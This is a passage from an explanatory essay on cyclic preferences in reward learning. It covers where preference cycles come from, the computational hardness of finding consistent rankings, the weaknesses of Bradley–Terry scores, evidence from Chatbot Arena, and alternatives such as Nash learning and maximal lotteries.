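A scoring function must contradict at least one judgment in every cycle, whatever features it uses. The harm these cycles do depends on what causes them and how common they are.

### Where cycles come from

One person can produce a cycle by using different criteria in different comparisons. Suppose a reader prefers the article with more sources, but picks the one with fewer misspellings when the number of sources differs by only one. Article A has one source and no misspellings, B has two sources and one misspelling, and C has three sources and two misspellings. The reader prefers A to B and B to C because of spelling, but prefers C to A because C has two more sources. The psychologist Amos Tversky described this pattern in 1969. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites his work as evidence that human preferences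 can be cyclic.

Chance errors also produce cycles. Suppose the true order is a, b, c, and each of the three judgments is wrong with probability q, independently of the others. They form a cycle if only the judgment between a and c is wrong, or if only the other two are. The probability is

q(1 − q)² + q²(1 − q) = q(1 − q),

which is 9% for an error rate of 10% and 21% for one of 30%. Tossing a coin for each judgment gives 25%.

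If each judgment is wrong with probability q, a person asked about the same pair twice gives different answers with probability 2q(1 − q). Errors alone put a triple in a cycle half as often. In the study where people compared answers to their own ChatGPT questions, participants reversed 32% of their choices after three days. If every pair were equally prone to error, that would put about 16% of triples in a cycle, even if everyone's real preferences were transitive. Cycles are evidence of intransitive preferences only if they are more common than errors alone would produce.

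Cycles can also appear when a learner pools the judgments of people who are each perfectly consistent.

| Reader | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A | B | C |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. The order A, B, C agrees with all three of the first reader's judgments but only one from each of the other two readers, for a total of five out of nine. No other order does better. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, trace this paradox to the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about it in the 1780s. The same cycle can appear in one person's judgments if their ranking shifts from day to day.

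If three people rank three items at random, the chance of a majority cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6%. With a very large number of people, it is 8.8%. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result that a majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. This can't be true of random rankings of three items, so the result presumably requires many items. A single cycle among thousands of answers may do little harm.

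### The order with the fewest disagreements

Any order must contradict at least one judgment in each cycle, so if no two cycles share a judgment, an order must contradict at least as many judgments as there are cycles. The nine judgments in the table split into four such cycles. One is "A over B, B over C, C over A", and the other three are pairs of opposite judgments, such as "A over B" and "B over A". Every order therefore contradicts at least four judgments, so the best possible order agrees with five of the nine.

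Cycles that share a judgment can't be counted this way. If someone prefers a to b, b to c, c to a, b to d and d to a, there are two cycles, but both contain "a over b", and the order b, c, d, a contradicts only that judgment. The limit can also be far too low. If each pair has one judgment, every cycle contains at least three judgments, so the limit is at most a third of all judgments, but even the best order may contradict nearly half.

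Finding the order that contradicts the fewest judgments is NP-hard, even when someone has judged every pair exactly once. For that case, Ailon, in *Active Learning Ranking from Pairwise Preferences with Almost Optimal Query Complexity*, describes a method by Kenyon and Schudy that gets within any chosen percentage of the minimum in polynomial time. If the best order contradicts 100 judgments, the method can find one that contradicts at most 101. Its running time grows exponentially as the chosen percentage shrinks, so it is mainly of theoretical interest.

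A much faster option is QuickSort, the standard sorting method. It picks a random item, puts everything preferred to that item on one side and everything else on the other, and sorts each side in the same way. On average, its ranking contradicts at most three times as many judgments as the best possible ranking. On a cycle of three items, it contradicts exactly one judgment, but which one depends on the item it picks first, so two runs may give different rankings.

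### When people have judged only some of the pairs

Most collections of judgments cover only a small share of the possible pairs, which can make it much harder to find the order that agrees with the most judgments. Agreeing with at least half is trivial, because each judgment agrees with either a given order or its reverse, and the better of the two can be chosen. According to *On the NP-Hardness of Approximating Ordering Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2013), no efficient method can guarantee any fixed improvement over half if the Unique Games Conjecture is true.

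Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the Unique Games Conjecture as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough. In these puzzles, every variable takes one of k values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of either one determines the value of the other. The conjecture is that for every δ > 0 there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some assignment satisfies at least 1 − δ of the constraints from puzzles where no assignment satisfies more than δ of them.

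OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that it comes with a certificate from the proof checker Lean. The results about orders no longer depend on an unproved conjecture. In the form given by *Hardness of Approximation for Morse Matching* (2018), they now mean that for any small δ > 0, the following task is NP-hard:

- Some order agrees with at least 1 − δ of the judgments.
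- Find an order that agrees with more than 1/2 + δ of them.

Even if some order agrees with 99% of the judgments, finding one that agrees with more than 51% is NP-hard. An efficient method that always found one would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

This adds to the similar result for linear classifiers, which relied on scores being linear in given features. Here, the task is hard even when the learner can give each item any score. Aaronson also mentions that OpenAI has direct hardness proofs, which don't need the conjecture, for ordinary constraint problems. Those problems have a fixed number of values per variable. In an ordering problem, the number of positions grows with the number of items, so the result about orders probably still needs the conjecture.

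The theorem doesn't rule out the approximation for sets in which every pair has been judged. It also doesn't apply when the judgments contain no cycle, because the items are then easy to sort. And because it is a worst-case result, an ordinary set of judgments with a few cycles may cause no trouble.

### How few judgments are enough

Judging every pair makes the problem easier to approximate, but it takes 499,500 judgments for 1,000 items. A random sample of pairs is a poor substitute if the best order contradicts few judgments. With n items, on the order of n log n / μ² random judgments are enough to find an order whose number of disagreements with the judgments is within μn² of the minimum. If the minimum is small, this guarantee is useful only when μ is tiny. To keep items within a constant number of places of their correct positions, μ has to shrink in proportion to 1/n, and the guarantee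 then requires more judgments than there are pairs.

Ailon solves this by choosing the pairs as his algorithm runs. The algorithm starts with a QuickSort order and repeatedly uses a sample of pairs to test whether moving one item would remove many disagreements with the judgments. It also divides the items into blocks and ranks every item in an earlier block ahead of every item in a later one. Some order that respects the blocks has at most 1 + ε times the minimum number of disagreements. Inside the large blocks, any order contradicts a substantial share of the judgments. A random sample is good enough there, because a small absolute error is also small compared with the minimum.

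To find the blocks, the algorithm needs on the order of

n log⁵ n / ε⁶

judgments on average. This grows only slightly faster than the number of items, while the number of pairs grows with its square. At realistic sizes it saves nothing. Ignoring the unknown constant and taking ε = 1, the formula drops below the number of pairs only at about a million items. With ε = 0.1, that takes about 65 trillion items. The result settles how the number of judgments has to grow, but it doesn't give a budget for an actual project.

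The blocks also don't solve the NP-hard part, because the items inside each block still have to be ordered. Ailon (2018), in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, suggests using an ordinary linear learner, such as a support vector machine, for this. The learner trains on sampled judgments between items in the same block and on artificial judgments between items in different blocks. The artificial judgments follow the order of the blocks, so people don't have to supply them.

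Another approach is to learn a preference function instead of a score. This function takes two items together and predicts which one people prefer, so its predictions can form cycles. *Preference-based learning to rank* (Ailon and Mohri, 2010) uses QuickSort to turn these predictions into a ranking. Ailon and Mohri prove that the share of pairs the ranking puts in the wrong order is, on average, at most twice the preference function's share. If the items fall into just two classes, such as relevant and irrelevant pages, the ranking is on average no worse than the function.

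The second guarantee requires randomness. With QuickSort, a preference function that is wrong on 25% of such pairs leads to at most 25% errors on average, while the best general guarantee for a method without randomness is 50%, no better than a random order. QuickSort also needs only a fraction of the possible comparisons, about 260 of the 1,225 among fifty paintings and about 11,000 of the 499,500 among 1,000 items.

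### A finer test for Bradley–Terry scores

A ranking has to match only the direction of people's preferences. The Bradley–Terry model also has to match their strength, so it can fail even when there is no majority cycle. Under the model, the log odds of preferring a to b,

ℓ(a, b) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

equal s(a) − s(b). The log odds therefore have to add up to zero around every cycle of compared items:

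ℓ(a, b) + ℓ(b, c) + ℓ(c, a) = 0.

Xing (2026) also proves the converse in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. If every such sum is zero, some set of scores reproduces all the probabilities exactly. In the earlier example, where people preferred a to b, b to c and a to c with 90% probability each, the sum is ln 9 + ln 9 − ln 9, or about 2.2, although the majority consistently ranks the items a, b, c.

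The errors can reverse the ranking. In an example by Xing, A is the best of three items and C is the worst, and the majority judges every pair correctly. The table shows the probabilities for one strength of preference, alongside the predictions of the best Bradley–Terry scores.

| Judgment | People's actual choices | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
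| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The scores put B first, although most people prefer A to either alternative. A theorem in Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, shows that if the learner can give each item any score and has unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks items by their average win rate against the items they are compared with. This is the Borda rule, a voting method. B ranks first here because its average win rate is 64%, compared with 60% for A.

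Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention. A's advantage over C may be large but hard to notice, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error, while C's faults may be obvious next to B. The Bradley–Terry model treats a nearly even split as a sign that two items are about equally good, but the judgments alone can't show whether they are. Weak attention also makes judgments less informative. For a close pair, halving attention roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed to find out which item is better.

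Passing the cycle test doesn't prove that the scores are right either, because a bias everyone shares, such as favoring long articles, can leave every sum at zero.

Another weakness of the Borda rule is that near-copies can change the result. Suppose 60% of readers prefer A to B, so A gets the higher score. Now add B′, a slightly worse paraphrase of B. The same 60% rank the three A, B, B′, and the other 40% rank them B, B′, A. A still wins 60% of its comparisons on average, but B now wins 70%, because it beats A 40% of the time and B′ every time. B gets the highest score, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models readily produce such paraphrases, and that removing exact copies before training doesn't solve the problem.

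Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. The fit then ranks items by how many majority contests they win, which returns A to first place in both examples. However, this treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority.

Dong and colleagues use the cycle sum to study how features affect reward models. They split the avoidable part of the loss into two terms, one from features that give different answers the same description and one from preferences that no single score can represent. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3. If the features don't distinguish A from C, the model has to predict 50% for that pair. Better features remove this restriction, but the log odds around the cycle still sum to 3 ln 2, or about 2.1. The best scores are then all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every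 pair and is off by about 17 percentage points.

In experiments with jokes, types of sushi and simulated data, richer features reduced the first term and increased the second. The total loss was often lowest with a moderate number of features. I doubt this is a general reason to prefer fewer features. Without extra restrictions, a learner with more features can reproduce every score that a learner with fewer can, so adding features never raises the lowest possible loss. The total loss was probably lowest at a moderate number because of how the experimenters fitted the scores.

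### How common cycles are

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and treated the models rather than individual answers as the items. Xing removed ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Xing then divided the variation in the log odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they can't.

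The cyclic part was 4.2% of the total. Sampling noise produces some cyclic variation even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, so Xing fitted the model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in these simulations and exceeded 3.5% in one in twenty of them. The excess in the real votes is therefore unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008), but it is small.

The best single scores lost correspondingly little information, 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a correction for noise. For an evenly matched pair, a loss of 0.0013 bits means the prediction is off by about 2 percentage points. On the cycle with three probabilities of 2/3, a single score would lose 0.08 bits per comparison, about sixty times as much.

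The excess was largest for coding questions. This fits the idea that people struggle to judge some answers, but it doesn't prove it, because the votes come from many people asking different questions, and pooling votes can create cycles by itself. Averaging over many questions can also hide cycles, because opposite cycles cancel out. So the figures don't show how often one person, or an AI judge, has intransitive preferences about particular answers. To measure that, an experimenter would have to show the same judge the same pairs several times and compare the number of cycles with the number that inconsistent judgments alone would produce.

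### Alternatives to a single score

If cycles come from pooling, one remedy is to learn a separate score for each person or group. In the example with three readers, three separate scores agree with all nine judgments, while a single score agrees with at most five. But each separate score is learned from less data. If ten groups divide the training judgments evenly and each needs its own weights, the earlier guarantee for separable judgments allows ten times the error rate on new pairs, such as 40% instead of 4%. Using shared weights plus a small correction for each group would reduce this problem. Separate scores also can't help if everyone has to get the same result. If the three readers share one front page, its order still agrees with at most five of their nine judgments.

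Better features help when a cycle comes from mixing different situations. People may rank three writing styles one way for legal questions and another way for jokes. A feature that combines the style with the type of request lets the score follow both rankings, as in the example of wine with fish or beef.

A model can also represent cycles directly. Huang and colleagues give each answer both an ordinary score r and a vector v of length one. In simplified form, their model predicts the log odds

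r(a) − r(b) + v(a)ᵀ W v(b),

where W is a matrix that makes the last term change sign when a and b swap places. In two dimensions, the last term can be the sine of the angle from v(a) to v(b). If three answers have equal scores and their vectors point in directions 120° apart, each answer beats the next with log odds of 0.87, or a probability of 70%.

The ordinary score is still necessary. The three vectors sum to zero, so a fourth answer's cyclic terms against them also sum to zero, and it can't beat all three through the cyclic part alone. An ordinary score 2 points above the others is enough for it to do so. Huang and colleagues prove that adding dimensions helps with some cycles but that no fixed number is enough for all of them.

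This design takes little compute because the network reads each answer only once. A model that reads both answers together would need 1,225 readings to compare every pair among fifty answers. But with a small Gemma model as the base, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, improved by only 1.23%. That gain may not come from representing cycles, since the extra vectors also give the model more capacity.

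A model that can represent cycles may have no best answer. Nash learning therefore searches for a mixture of answers that no alternative beats on average, which social choice theorists call a maximal lottery. For the symmetric cycle with probabilities of 2/3, this mixture gives each answer a third of the time, and any answer compared against it wins half the time.

Suppose instead that people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%, and that the original language model writes all three answers equally often. The table shows how often the trained model writes each answer under each method. The first three methods work with log odds and keep the model close to the original, while the last uses only the win rates.

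| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| Markov chain | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Nash learning | 44% | 16% | 40% |
| Maximal lottery | 17% | 17% | 67% |

The maximal lottery mostly chooses C, although A has the highest average win rate. B is the only answer that beats C, but B loses to A by so much that it is rarely worth choosing. The lottery also avoids the paraphrase problem. In the earlier example, A beats both B and B′, so the lottery always chooses A.

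Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, criticize Nash learning as pessimistic because it prepares for an opponent who always picks the most damaging alternative. They propose the Markov chain in the table, which repeatedly draws a new answer, favouring those that people prefer to the current one, until the proportions of answers settle.

Both methods need a model of every pairwise preference, and neither picks a single best answer. By design, the same question may get different answers if it is asked twice. A mixture that does well on average can also be bad for individuals. If the three readers in the first example get A, B and C equally often, each gets their least favourite a third of the time.

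### Reasons to keep one score

The strongest practical argument for a single score is that the alternatives often produce similar results. Koriyama and Liang prove that when the cyclic part of the preferences is small, Nash learning and their Markov chain both give results close to those of training on a single reward. The cyclic part was small in the Arena votes. Even with the strong cycle in the table, keeping the model close to the original made the three methods' results fairly similar.

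A single score is also much easier to use. A developer can store one number per answer, sort by it, discard everything below a threshold and check why an answer scored badly. A cyclic model only predicts how an answer compares with particular other answers.

Reproducing the cycles in people's judgments isn't always desirable. If a cycle comes from tiredness or an overlooked detail, a model that learns it is learning the judges' mistakes. The judges might want to revise their judgments if someone showed them the cycle. Giving them more time for each judgment, or help with checking the facts, would then be better than using a more flexible model. This argument is much weaker when the cycle comes from groups with different values, because nobody has made a mistake that more careful judging could correct.
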